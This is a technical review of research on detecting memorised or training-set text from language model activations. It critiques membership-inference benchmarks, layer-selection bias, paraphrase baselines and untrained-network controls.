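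Another of Slonski's experiments is more favourable to the probe. When five exact copies of a memorised speech were placed before it, the probe's output at layer 15 dropped from 98.6 to 40.8. A model predicts repeated text with near certainty, so the output should have stayed high if the probe measured only confidence. The drop suggests that the probe can distinguish reciting from memory from copying text in the context, which is one of the distinctions Slonski had in mind when he chose the neuron.

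### Comparison with text classifiers

In *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, Patel and Wang (2024) fitted probes to detect regurgitation, the output of memorised training text. They report that the probes outperformed text classifiers in a wide range of generalisation settings and needed fewer training examples and parameters. They then used the probes to build a filter that rejects flagged completions and samples replacements.

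A text classifier uses only the words, not the model's internal state, so its accuracy indicates how well wording alone predicts the labels. Comparing the classifier with a probe on new kinds of text is a stricter test, because a classifier that has learned to recognise newspaper prose should fail on poems, while a probe that detects a signature of memorisation shared across kinds of text should still work.

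A small text classifier is a fairly weak baseline, however, because a probe can outperform it by using information about topic and style in the activations, without detecting memorisation. A more convincing comparison would fit the same probe to the activations of a second language model of similar size that had not been trained on the texts. If that probe worked equally well, the original probe's advantage over the classifier would come from a better representation of the text rather than from memorisation.

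### Detecting training membership

Most research on detecting training text from activations concerns membership, which means only whether a text was in the training data. Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 50 per cent is no better than chance.

An outside auditor seldom knows any of a model's training texts, and so has no labelled examples of them to fit a probe on. In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) create such examples by fine-tuning a copy of the model. They collect texts that the model can't have seen, because they are too recent or ChatGPT has just written them, and fine-tune the copy on a random half. They then train a logistic probe to separate the two halves using the copy's activations at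 the last token, and apply the probe to the original model. They put each text in a template that ends by asking whether the statement is correct, which raised the AUC on one benchmark from 54.3 to 59.2.

| Test set | Model | Source of non-members | Probe AUC | Best output-based AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pythia-2.8B | Later Wikipedia text | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| ArxivMIA | OpenLLaMA-13B | Later research abstracts | 60.3 | 55.9 |
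| PubMedQA | Contam-1.4b | Same dataset | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Contam-1.4b | Same dataset | 51.9 | 50.0 |

The probe has the highest score in every row, but the scores are much lower where members and non-members come from the same dataset. Other researchers deliberately trained Contam-1.4b on benchmark questions, with PubMedQA included once and CommonsenseQA twice. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small number of copies. With about 800 texts of each class in the test set, an AUC near 50 has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. The PubMedQA result is therefore probably above chance, but the CommonsenseQA result may not be, even though its questions appeared twice as often in the training data.

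Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, offers another explanation for the pattern. On the two benchmarks with higher scores, the non-members are newer than the members, so they also differ in topic and vocabulary. Those differences could account for part of those scores.

### A classifier that never sees the model

Suppose a benchmark contains 400 computer science abstracts from a model's training data (members) and 400 newer ones (non-members), the same class sizes as in the computer science part of ArxivMIA. The newer abstracts cover different topics, so the term "LLM" appears in 2 per cent of the members and 30 per cent of the non-members. These percentages are invented. A classifier labels every abstract that contains "LLM" a non-member and every other abstract a member.

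| | Contains "LLM" | Does not | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 members | 8 | 392 | 392 |
| 400 non-members | 120 | 280 | 120 |

The rule gets 512 of the 800 abstracts right, or 64 per cent. To find its AUC, draw one member and one non-member at random. The rule ranks them correctly if only the non-member contains the term, which happens with probability 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.294. It ranks them wrongly with probability 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014. The remaining 0.692 are ties, which count as half:

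AUC = 0.294 + 0.692/2 = 0.64

Liu and colleagues' probe scored an AUC of 64.3 on the real abstracts with the model TinyLLaMA. The invented rule does about as well without running any model. It would also pass a test on new abstracts from the same two periods, because vocabulary did change between them. Held-out testing can detect a classifier that has learned individual examples by rote, but not one that has learned the wrong property. If the abstracts were pooled and randomly split into training and non-training groups, the term would be equally common in both and the rule's AUC would fall to about 50.

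Differences in source have the same effect. If the members come from one website and the non-members from another, a probe can tell them apart by formatting, spelling or typical length.

Liu and colleagues' design only partly prevents the probe from relying on dates. They fit the probe to randomly chosen halves of one set of texts, so its training labels carry no information about dates. But they choose the layer and the fine-tuning learning rate by performance on part of the benchmark, where the labels do correlate with dates. Searching over many settings can therefore select a probe direction that happens to separate old text from new.

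Their results also suggest that the two halves of ArxivMIA differ in more than whether the model was trained on them. The simplest output-based method, which treats a low loss as evidence of membership, has an AUC of 45.1 with TinyLLaMA. A variant that adjusts for how well each text compresses scores 38.0 on the computer science abstracts. Scores this far below 50 mean that the model tends to predict the newer abstracts better than the ones in its training data. Memorisation would raise the scores, and sampling error is too small to explain them.

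Das and colleagues ran blind classifiers, which use the text but not the target model, on several published benchmarks. According to Braun, they reached high AUCs, including on WikiMIA. A membership score on such a benchmark is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how well a classifier does using the text alone.

### High scores on the Pile's own split

The Pile comes with a test set that its creators held back from training, which allows a fairer comparison. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark called MIMIR from it, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. They found that output-based methods barely beat chance on Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. According to Braun, they attribute this to the huge corpus, which the models saw only about once, and to the many near-duplicates, which make the distinction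 between members and non-members less clear.

Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) report far higher scores on the same benchmark in *Neural Breadcrumbs*. Their method, memTrace, summarises how a model processes a text as a list of features. For Pythia-1B there are 2,085, covering attention patterns, confidence in predictions, changes between layers and some smaller groups. The text is then classified by a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than by a linear probe. The AUCs below come from five-fold cross-validation, in which the researchers test the classifier on each fifth of the texts after training it on the other four-fifths. Chance performance would give an AUC of 0.50.

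| Model | Wikipedia | PubMed Central | Hacker News | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The output-based methods in the same comparison score between 0.47 and 0.56 on Wikipedia. Most of them apply a fixed formula, whereas the random forest learns from labelled examples of both classes and can exploit any consistent difference between them. Makhija and colleagues do not include a baseline classifier trained on the text alone, which would show whether such a difference exists.

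Members and non-members probably differ somewhat because of how MIMIR was filtered. Non-members were removed if more than 80 per cent of their 13-word sequences also appeared in the training data. The same filter could not be applied to members, whose sequences all appear there, so heavily templated documents can remain among the members after similar non-members have been removed. For GitHub, Makhija and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 20 per cent, and the AUC with Pythia-1B rose from 0.73 to 0.84. They take this to mean that less overlap makes membership clearer. But a stricter filter also makes the two groups of texts less alike, which would help even a classifier that doesn't use the model.

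Larger Pythia models memorise more, so scores should rise with model size if the features reflect memorisation. The Wikipedia score does rise, from 0.65 to 0.89, but the Hacker News score stays within 0.02 over a hundredfold range in size. A difference in the texts themselves seems a more natural explanation for the Hacker News result, since even a small model's features could capture it.

Makhija and colleagues also tested the trained classifier on altered members, in which another model had replaced about 15 per cent of the words. With Pythia-1B, it classified only 14.6 per cent of the altered Wikipedia texts as members. A classifier that relied on topic alone should have classified more of them as members, because changing a few words rarely changes the topic. But substituted words also make a text harder to predict, and the classifier relies most on confidence features for Wikipedia.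 It could therefore be detecting either exact storage or fluent, predictable prose.

Other detectors use different internal measurements. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention patterns and how they shift when the input changes, and *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) uses the activations of individual neurons. Both report better detection than output-based methods, but their scores also need to be compared with scores obtained from the text alone.

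### Activation probes on matched texts

Braun tried to build that comparison into the test. His starting requirement is that someone who reads only the texts cannot tell the two groups apart better than chance. Only assigning texts to the groups at random before training guarantees this, and researchers can rarely do that because they would have to control the training. *Hubble* (2025) addresses a related problem with a suite of open models for controlled experiments. With ordinary models, it is hard to tell whether a sentence was memorised because it was simple or because it was repeated.

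Braun found that subtracting a text-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's can fail badly as a correction for remaining differences. In his simulated data, which contained no memorisation, the text-only classifier's accuracy fell from 65 to 57 per cent as the number of text features grew, because a classifier with more features needs more examples to learn the same difference. This made the probe appear to have an advantage. Depending on the number of text features, the correction falsely indicated memorisation between 3 and 99 per cent of the time.

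He therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes with depth, since the initial token vectors already reflect wording but can't reflect memory of a passage. His statistic is

T = Σ w(d) × [accuracy(d) − baseline accuracy(d)]

where the sum runs over depths and the weights w(d) add up to zero, so any constant advantage cancels. The baseline comes from running the same probe on two groups of texts that are both absent from training but differ in their surface features. For benchmark questions he reads the activations before the answer appears. A probe that reads them afterwards might detect that the model knows the answer, which could be true without contamination.

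On real Pythia models, four well-matched comparisons from the Pile gave no evidence of a membership signal, and neither did models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. One result initially appeared significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the random variation in the baseline, which is itself an estimate. That variation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the distribution he had first used to judge significance.

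These null results do not rule out a familiarity direction. If the two sources of variation are independent, as Braun assumes, including both makes the reference distribution about 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide, so the test could easily miss a modest signal. It also cannot detect a signal that is equally strong at every depth. Braun concludes that whether transformers have a familiarity direction remains an open question.

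His results don't directly refute memTrace, which uses attention and confidence features and a nonlinear classifier. Running a text-only classifier on exactly the texts Makhija and colleagues used would be a more direct check. If it scored close to 0.5 on Wikipedia, their 0.89 would be strong evidence that membership can be detected from the model's internal processing.

Whether a probe can separate ordinary training documents from held-out ones would not settle whether memorised texts share a detectable pattern in the model's activations, because a model memorises only a small part of its training data. A probe might fail this test and still recognise a licence that the model has memorised.

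## How the choice of layer changes the result

Pythia-70M has seven depths at which a researcher can fit a probe, and the apparent strength of the memorisation signature depends on which one they report. Rupa and Andy test every depth in the same way, scoring each text with a probe fitted on the others. From that accuracy they subtract the paraphrase baseline, which is the accuracy of the same procedure at separating two sets of rewritten texts that the model has not memorised. The difference is the memorisation gap. For their set of eight texts, the results are:

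| Depth | Accuracy on held-out texts | Paraphrase baseline | Memorisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.563 | 0.500 | +0.063 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.533 | +0.116 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.568 | +0.307 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.503 | +0.291 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.494 | +0.430 |
| 5 | 0.891 | 0.488 | +0.403 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.455 | +0.537 |

The largest gap is +0.537. The average over the six layers is +0.347, or +0.307 with depth 0 included. Choosing the middle of the network in advance gives a gap of +0.291. All four figures summarise the table correctly, but the highest is nearly twice the lowest.

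A researcher can also average over a band of layers. In an earlier version of their paper, Rupa and Andy reported an average of +0.33 for depths 11 to 21 of GPT-2 Medium. The average over all 24 layers is +0.191. The band ends at the peak and omits the weaker early layers, so its average was bound to be higher.

The choice of layer also changes comparisons between models. GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, which has 7.2 billion parameters, have almost equally strong signatures at their peak layers (+0.449 and +0.471). But when averaged across layers, GPT-2 Medium's signature is about two thirds as strong as Mistral-7B's (+0.191 against +0.297).

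With only eight texts, small differences between depths mean little. Each text contributes 0.125 of the accuracy, which is more than the 0.107 by which the gap at depth 6 exceeds the gap at depth 4. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the training labels, accuracy ranged from 0.375 at depth 2 to 0.549 at depth 6, although it should have been about 0.5 at every depth.

### The peak moves

Rupa and Andy's seven-text set is the eight-text set without the Python shebang. Removing that one line moves the peak from depth 6 to depth 4, where the gap is +0.643. On their 30 documents from the Pile, the peak is at depth 3, with a gap of +0.413. The same seven texts also give different peaks in different sizes of Pythia:

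| Model | Texts | Average gap | Depth of peak | Share of network depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | +0.347 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-70M | 7 | +0.323 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | +0.278 | 11 of 12 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-410M | 7 | +0.334 | 9 of 24 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-1B | 7 | +0.274 | 11 of 16 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | +0.191 | 21 of 24 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +0.297 | 11 of 32 | 0.34 |

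Across the four Pythia sizes, the average gap stays between +0.274 and +0.334, while the position of the peak varies by more than half the network's depth. The average is therefore the more reproducible result. An earlier version of the paper gives the same average for the seven texts on Pythia-70M, but a peak of +0.554 at depth 6.

The gap of +0.643 is also partly due to a low baseline. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the paraphrase baseline at depth 4 must be 0.357 or lower, compared with 0.494 for eight texts. A baseline that far below chance is not evidence of memorisation, but subtracting it makes the gap at least 0.143 larger than subtracting chance would. Measured against chance, the gap could be at most 0.5.

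At depth 6, the gap changed in the opposite direction, falling from +0.537 to +0.241 without the shebang. This drop is surprising because the probe had scored at least 0.958 on every text in the eight-text set at that depth. Either the refitted probes did much worse on texts the earlier probe had classified almost perfectly, or the baseline rose well above chance. A change in the baseline would not be evidence about where the signature is in the model.

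### Picking the best depth on the test data

Reporting the result from the best layer introduces a bias even if each test is sound. Suppose a probe has learned nothing and we test it on seven text pairs. Assume for simplicity that it gets each pair entirely right or entirely wrong, with equal probability. Of the 128 possible outcomes, seven have exactly six pairs right and one has all seven right, so the chance of getting at least six pairs right is 8/128, or 6.25 per cent.

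Suppose we repeat the test at five layers and report the best result. If the results were independent, the probability that a probe performing at chance would score below six out of seven at every layer would be 0.9375⁵, or 0.724. We would therefore report an accuracy of 6/7 or better 27.6 per cent of the time.

Sign correction increases the bias. Sign-corrected accuracy is the larger of a probe's accuracy and one minus that accuracy, because anyone can reverse a probe's answers. A score of one out of seven therefore counts as six out of seven, which doubles the number of lucky outcomes at each depth.

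| What we report for the uninformative probe | Average | Chance of 6/7 or better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at one depth | 0.500 | 6.3% |
| Sign-corrected accuracy at one depth | 0.656 | 12.5% |
| Best accuracy over five depths | 0.715 | 27.6% |
| Best sign-corrected accuracy over five depths | 0.788 | 48.7% |

Rupa and Andy simulated an uninformative probe and got the same 0.656 for seven texts. For thirty texts they got 0.572, so a larger set reduces the bias considerably.

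Results at different depths of a real model are not independent, because each layer passes on most of its input vector and adds to it. This makes the true bias smaller than in the calculation, by an amount that depends on the model. A permutation test can measure the bias by shuffling the labels, running the procedure at every depth, recording the best result, and repeating with new shuffles. For Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy report that the largest sign-corrected accuracy over depths 2 to 6 has a 95th percentile of 0.929 under shuffled labels, so meaningless labels would produce a best result at least that high about one time in twenty.

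In the simplified calculation, the 95th percentile is 0.857 for one depth and 1.000 for the best of five. The measured value lies between them, as we would expect if the depths overlap.

Rupa and Andy's comparison of deletion methods also reports 0.929, as the sign-corrected accuracy of the unmodified Pythia-70M at depth 6. Because this accuracy comes from one depth, it should be compared with shuffled results at depth 6 alone, not with the 95th percentile for the best of five depths. The 95th percentile at depth 6 can't be higher than the one for the best of five and is probably lower, so the result probably exceeds it. Comparing the best of several depths with a threshold for one depth, on the other hand, makes a weak result look strong.

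Selecting the depth matters much less for the 30 Pile documents. The sign-corrected accuracy at their peak depth is 0.965, which is 10.5 standard deviations above the average of 200 shuffled runs. Rupa and Andy picked that depth because the gap was largest there. That choice could not produce a result this far from chance, because the best of seven independent draws from a normal distribution is on average only 1.35 standard deviations above the mean.

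### Ways to avoid the bias

The simplest remedy is to fix the depth before looking at the results. One can choose it using a separate set of texts, but the peak's depth is unstable, so the measured gap can be much smaller than the maximum. Choosing by the Pile documents gives depth 3, where the eight-text set has a gap of +0.291, just over half its maximum. Another option is always to use the last layer, which has the advantage of showing no positive gap in an untrained Pythia-70M. On the seven-text set, the last layer has a gap of +0.241, against a peak of +0.643. Averaging over all the layers also avoids selection, but it includes layers where the signature may be absent.

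A second approach chooses the layer inside each training fold. With eight pairs, the researcher holds one out and runs a leave-one-out test on the other seven at each of the six layers. The researcher then fits a final probe on those seven pairs at the layer that did best, and tests it on the held-out pair. Repeating this for every pair takes 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 inner fits and eight final ones, which is little computation for logistic regression. The chosen layer may differ from one held-out pair to the next, so the result measures how well the whole procedure works and cannot establish that any particular layer is special. The choice will also be noisy, because each inner test has only seven pairs.

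The third remedy keeps the maximum but compares it with maxima from shuffled data, as in the 0.929 calculation. Every choice, including probe settings and sign, has to be repeated in each shuffle. The labels should also be shuffled by whole text, because the 24 vectors from one text are nearly identical.

A small set of pairs can provide only limited evidence. With seven pairs, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to assign the labels within pairs. Reversing the labels in all seven pairs leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the real labelling always ties with its reverse, and the p-value cannot be lower than 2/128, or about 0.016. With thirty pairs there are over a billion labellings, and this limit no longer matters.

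For the four Pythia sizes, Rupa and Andy report average gaps of 5.1 to 8.2 standard deviations above shuffled accuracy. The standard deviations measure how much shuffled accuracy varies across layers within a model. The gaps cannot be converted into p-values, because the layers overlap and there are only seven texts. A permutation test of the average gap would give a p-value.

### Which layers take part in recitation

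The layer where the probe is most accurate may not be where the model stores memorised text. Researchers who have looked for that place directly, by examining weights or disabling parts of the network, disagree about where it is.

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied the 12-layer GPT-Neo 125M. They collected 442 paragraphs in which the model, given 50 tokens, reproduces the next 50 exactly. They then computed gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would affect the model's predictions, for samples of memorised and unmemorised paragraphs. The gradients for memorised paragraphs were more concentrated in the lower layers. Updating only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients removed more of the memorised text than updating all the weights, and did less damage to other continuations. Updating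 a random 0.1 per cent did not work.

One attention head in the second layer stood out, and it attended mainly to the rarest tokens in the prompt. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head determines which earlier positions to draw on. However, Stoehr and colleagues got results that pointed to other components when they copied activations between runs of the model, and they describe memorisation as spread over many layers.

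Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They altered one layer at a time so that each position attended only to itself and the layer could not bring in information from earlier tokens. This greatly reduced recitation and hardly affected benchmark scores in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B, but it harmed the model's general abilities in early layers.

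This experiment identifies a good place to interrupt recitation, which may not be where the text is stored. Exact reproduction fails at the first wrong token, but small changes in the output can leave a multiple-choice benchmark score unchanged. Disabling a late layer may therefore disrupt the model just enough to stop recitation without lowering its benchmark score. Disabling an early layer does too much general damage for us to learn much about memorised text.

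*Guess or Recall?* attributes the disagreement to the choice of texts. It trained image-recognition networks on the attention patterns of Pythia models and examined which Pythia layers the networks relied on. For text whose continuation is largely predictable from the prompt, the networks relied on the lower layers of Pythia-12B, especially layer 6. For other memorised text, they relied most on the last layers. Code, which is often predictable in this way, made up 54 per cent of Stoehr and colleagues' samples. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. It shows which layers a second network uses to classify attention patterns, and nobody disabled those layers in Pythia to test their role.

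*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found that the lower layers were the most involved in memorisation, even with code and repetitive sequences excluded. The study estimated how much each parameter of several Pythia models contributed to learning 64 memorised passages. In Pythia-1B, setting about two in every 100,000 parameters outside the embeddings to zero was enough to stop exact recitation of all the passages.

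Eichin and colleagues then disabled individual attention heads. Disabling one head in the first layer left Pythia-1B able to recite only 6 of the 64 passages, but also raised its loss on unmemorised text by about 0.25. They searched models of 1.4 billion parameters or more in the same way and found no such head. The input embeddings had also received high parameter scores, but zeroing them damaged predictions on other text as quickly as it removed the memorised passages. A high score was therefore not enough to show that a parameter specifically stores memorised text.

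Some of the variation may come from the models themselves. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, disabled heads in six model families by replacing each head's output with the average of the others in its layer. The heads important for recitation were distributed over the layers similarly within a family but differently across families. The peak of Rupa and Andy's signature, however, moves from 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network within the Pythia family alone. If the peak marked the layers responsible for recitation, we would expect it to vary less within a family.

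### Readable at one depth, stored at another

A model stores memorised text in its weights, but a probe reads the activations those weights produce from an input. A signal written at layer 1 may still be readable at layer 6, and may even be easier to read there. Suppose an early layer shifts the activations of memorised texts by 1 unit along some direction, and the standard deviation along that direction is 1 within each class. The best threshold then classifies 69 per cent of the texts correctly. If later layers cancel some of the unrelated variation and reduce the standard deviation to 0.25, accuracy rises to 98 per cent. Probe accuracy then peaks late in the network, although the later layers have added no information about memorisation.

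The position of the token being probed causes a further delay. Rupa and Andy read only the last token, but a model may recognise a passage at a much earlier one. In one of Stoehr and colleagues' examples, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt made the model's continuation go wrong almost immediately. A last-token probe can detect what the model computes at such a word only after a later attention layer has copied it to the last token.

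A last-token probe may also miss the step that starts recitation. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that can perform a given function. They found that the circuits that start a memorised passage could also continue it, but those that only continue it could not start it. By the last token of a licence, the model is well into the passage, so its state may reflect continuation more than retrieval.

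A probe on late layers could be detecting the model's confidence in its next prediction rather than memorisation, because those layers prepare that prediction. Removing the signature of memorisation at one depth also doesn't establish where it comes from. When Rupa and Andy deleted the probe direction at depth 4, the signature had partly recovered by depth 6.

Disabling components is also an ambiguous way to locate recitation. If disabling a head in the first layer stops recitation, the head may hold part of the text, or it may supply something that a later store needs in order to respond. In Pythia-1B, the head that Eichin and colleagues identified is in the first of 16 layers, while Rupa and Andy's signature peaks at depth 11. The two studies used different texts, and Eichin and colleagues used the version of the model trained on deduplicated data, but the results would not contradict each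 other even under identical conditions.

Rupa and Andy compared the two kinds of location within one network, their small transformer with nine planted codes. They identified the three of its 32 attention heads with the largest effect on recall and trained the model to remove the signature from those heads' outputs only. The lowest probability among the nine codes fell from 0.98 to about 0.00003, but the best probe still had a sign-corrected accuracy of 0.83 to 0.89, depending on the strength of the training penalty. Applying the same kind of training to the whole residual stream lowered the probe's accuracy further, to between 0.78 and 0.81. In this network, at least, much of the signal the probe detects lies outside the heads most responsible for recall.

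## What a probe finds in an untrained network

An untrained network is a useful control for a memorisation probe. Its weights are random, so it has memorised nothing, and any memorisation gap the probe finds must come from the texts, the architecture or chance. The researcher replaces the trained model's weights with random ones and repeats the whole probing procedure on the same texts. Rupa and Andy did this for Pythia-70M and found an average gap of +0.188 over the six layers of the untrained network, against +0.323 for the trained one.

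### How random weights carry a text forward

Random weights scramble a text's vectors but lose little of the information in them. The initial lookup gives each token a random vector of 512 numbers. Two such vectors are nearly at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04), so each token has a direction almost to itself, and a weighted sum can pick it out.

The first attention layer then brings in the earlier tokens. With random parameters, a head's attention scores are all close to zero, so it weights every position about equally, whereas a trained head gives some positions much more weight than others. The untrained head's output is roughly the average of all the token vectors so far, multiplied by a random matrix. Averaging discards word order but preserves information about which tokens occurred and how often.

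A small calculation shows how good that record is. If a 50-token passage contains one token three times and 47 others once each, and each distinct token has a random vector of length one in 512 dimensions, then projecting the average onto the repeated token's vector gives about 3/50, or 0.06. The other 47 tokens add noise with a standard deviation of √47 / (50 × √512), or 0.006, so the repeated token's signal is about ten times the noise. For a token that appears once, the signal is still about three times the noise. The random matrix does little harm because a linear probe can compensate for it with different weights.

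Information about position survives less well, because Pythia encodes position only in attention's comparisons between tokens, and with random weights those comparisons barely affect the output. Text length still affects the average, though. A five-token lead-in makes up 9 per cent of the average when a 50-token text follows it, and 5 per cent when the text has 100 tokens. A probe could therefore separate the memorised texts from the comparison texts if the memorised ones were consistently longer.

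Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, found that classifiers did strikingly well on syntactic tasks when they read the states of a frozen, randomly initialised recurrent network. The effect disappeared when the classifiers had less training data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found a similar result for a newer method, which splits activations into separate, describable features. Automated scoring rated the features from random transformers about as interpretable as those from trained ones.

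Rupa and Andy's probes train on only six pairs of texts in each fold of the seven-text set. Given Zhang and Bowman's result, probes on random weights should have done badly with so little data, but the gap was still there. The most likely reason is that the originals and the rewrites differ in some simple, consistent way that a probe can learn from a few examples.

### Why the paraphrase baseline leaves a gap

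The paraphrase baseline is meant to remove differences in wording, but it compares two sets of rewrites, so it doesn't capture any general difference between rewrites and originals.

Suppose all seven originals contain the word "software" and all the rewrites use "program" instead. A probe fitted on six pairs in an untrained network could learn the directions of those two tokens and classify the seventh pair correctly. The baseline compares two sets of texts that both contain "program", so it stays near 0.5. The memorisation gap would then be about +0.5, even though the network has never been trained.

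Rupa and Andy explain the untrained gap in a similar way, saying that the random layers pass on the identity of the tokens. In an earlier version of their paper, they tested the trained network with 12 memorised openings and comparison texts matched in vocabulary. Matching lowered the probe's accuracy at depth 0 from 0.79 to 0.36. Accuracy averaged 0.59 at depth 1 and stayed between 0.64 and 0.73 at depths 2 to 6. That supports the explanation for the shallowest readings and suggests that the deeper ones contain something else. A more direct test would be to run the matched texts through an untrained network, where the gap should vanish at every depth if token identity fully explains it.

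### The numbers for Pythia-70M

The control used the seven-text set, so the right comparison is with the trained network's results on the same seven texts:

| Memorisation gap | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average over depths 1 to 6 | +0.323 | +0.188 |
| Highest value | +0.643 (depth 4) | +0.327 (depth 1) |
| Depth 6 | +0.241 | −0.042 |

The average gap in the untrained network is 58 per cent of the average gap in the trained one. This ratio doesn't measure how much of the trained network's gap comes from wording. Training may have replaced the surface cues with better ones at some depths, in which case wording accounts for less than 58 per cent of the trained gap.

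The effect in the untrained network also extends well beyond the first layer. For all six gaps to average +0.188, the four at depths 2 to 5 must average +0.211. The effect is gone at depth 6, possibly because each random layer adds another scrambled mixture to the residual stream, until a probe with six training pairs can no longer find the useful direction.

Most of the evidence that training matters comes from depths 4 and 6. No layer of the untrained network has a gap above +0.327, so the trained network leads by at least 0.316 at depth 4. It leads by 0.283 at depth 6. Its lead over all six layers adds up to 0.810, which leaves at most 0.211 for the other four depths, or about 0.05 each on average.

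Both leads should be treated with some caution. The lead at depth 4 is the largest of six, and a low paraphrase baseline inflates it. The lead at depth 6 does not depend on picking the best layer, but it means the probe classified about two more of the seven texts correctly.

### The revised claim

Versions 1 and 2 of the paper made the stronger claim that the untrained gap collapses at depth 6, where the trained signature peaks. If that were right, random weights could explain the weak early part of the signature but none of its strongest part.

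However, the peak at depth 6 comes from the eight-text set. For the seven texts used in the control, the trained network's gap peaks at depth 4 in the current version. The untrained network's gap does collapse at depth 6, but the trained network's gap is also fairly weak there, below its own average.

Rupa and Andy now describe the untrained control as "not a null", meaning that random weights also produce a positive gap. Training therefore can't explain all of a positive gap in a trained model. An earlier version described the trained average as about 16 times the untrained one, but the averages it gives are +0.347 for trained (eight texts) and +0.19 for untrained (seven texts), a ratio of 1.8.

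### One network, one architecture

Rupa and Andy describe a single untrained network and do not say whether they tried several sets of random weights. They refitted the trained model's probes with five random seeds, and the average gap varied by less than 0.001. Those seeds change only the starting point of the fit, and logistic regression reaches practically the same answer from any starting point. The small variation therefore does not show how much the gap would differ between random networks.

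This would be easy to measure, since a random network needs no training. If the trained model's gap were larger than the gaps in 19 random versions of Pythia-70M, the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05. With 99 random versions, it could be as low as 0.01. The researcher would have to choose the depth in advance or use the largest gap across depths in every network.

GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B have no untrained control. This matters most for GPT-2 Medium, whose average gap of +0.191 is almost the same as the +0.188 of the untrained Pythia-70M. The two models differ in architecture and the text sets are not identical, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but the average is no evidence that GPT-2 Medium does better than random weights would. Its peak of +0.449 is more encouraging, because no layer of the untrained Pythia-70M came close to it, but it is the highest value from 24 layers.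 Mistral-7B has a higher average, +0.297, based on only five texts.

### A trained model that never saw the texts

Even a perfect result against random weights would show only that the gap depends on some kind of training. A trained model has learned English, legal phrasing, the layout of source code and much else, any of which might help a probe separate originals from rewrites.

Testing a probe on an untrained network can't show whether the probe detects unusual text rather than memorised text, because the network hasn't learned what text is usual. For example, the rewrite of the MIT licence opens by withholding permission from everyone for ever, which is unusual for a licence. A model trained on plenty of other legal text, but on no copy of the MIT licence, might well distinguish the unusual rewrite from the original. If the other rewrites are unusual in similar ways, a probe could learn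 to detect that and would pass a leave-one-out test.

The better control is a second model trained without the target texts. It should start from the same random weights as the first and process the same documents in the same order, with each target text replaced by another document of equal length. The researcher also has to remove near-duplicates of the target texts, or the second model may learn the texts anyway. Any difference in the memorisation gap between the two models would then come from exposure to the texts, apart from random variation in training.

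Swapping the texts between the models improves the design further. From a set of 60 unfamiliar texts, model A trains on many copies of 30 chosen at random, and model B trains on many copies of the other 30. Each text then serves as a memorised text in one model and an unmemorised one in the other, so nobody has to write paraphrases.

Because every label is reversed between models A and B, any single rule based only on wording has an average accuracy of 50 per cent across the two. For example, if a rule that calls every text containing "software" memorised is right about 40 of the 60 texts for model A, it is right about only the other 20 for model B. A single probe that averages well above 50 per cent across both models must therefore be using something that differs between them. A separate probe for each model would also work, because random assignment leaves the wording unrelated to the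 labels except by chance.

This is feasible for a model as small as Pythia-70M. Training it on 300 billion tokens takes roughly 6 × 70 million × 300 billion = 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or a few hundred hours on one data-centre processor. Fine-tuning an existing model on the target texts would be much quicker, but a few intensive passes over a text may not leave the same traces as copies scattered through pre-training.

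Rupa and Andy don't report a comparison between Pythia-70M models trained with and without the memorised texts, although they trained a small "clean teacher" network for one of their deletion experiments. The Hubble models come in matched versions trained with and without inserted texts, so a researcher could run much of the comparison on them. The closest result for activations is Braun's null result on deliberately contaminated models, but a model can train on a benchmark question without memorising it, so his result doesn't show what happens with texts that a model can recite.

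### Predicting memorisation in advance

Some texts are easier to memorise than others. If a model's activations reflect this, a probe fitted on memorised and unmemorised texts may learn to detect how memorisable a text is. It would then give much the same answers on a model that had never seen the texts. Neither random weights nor careful paraphrasing removes this problem.

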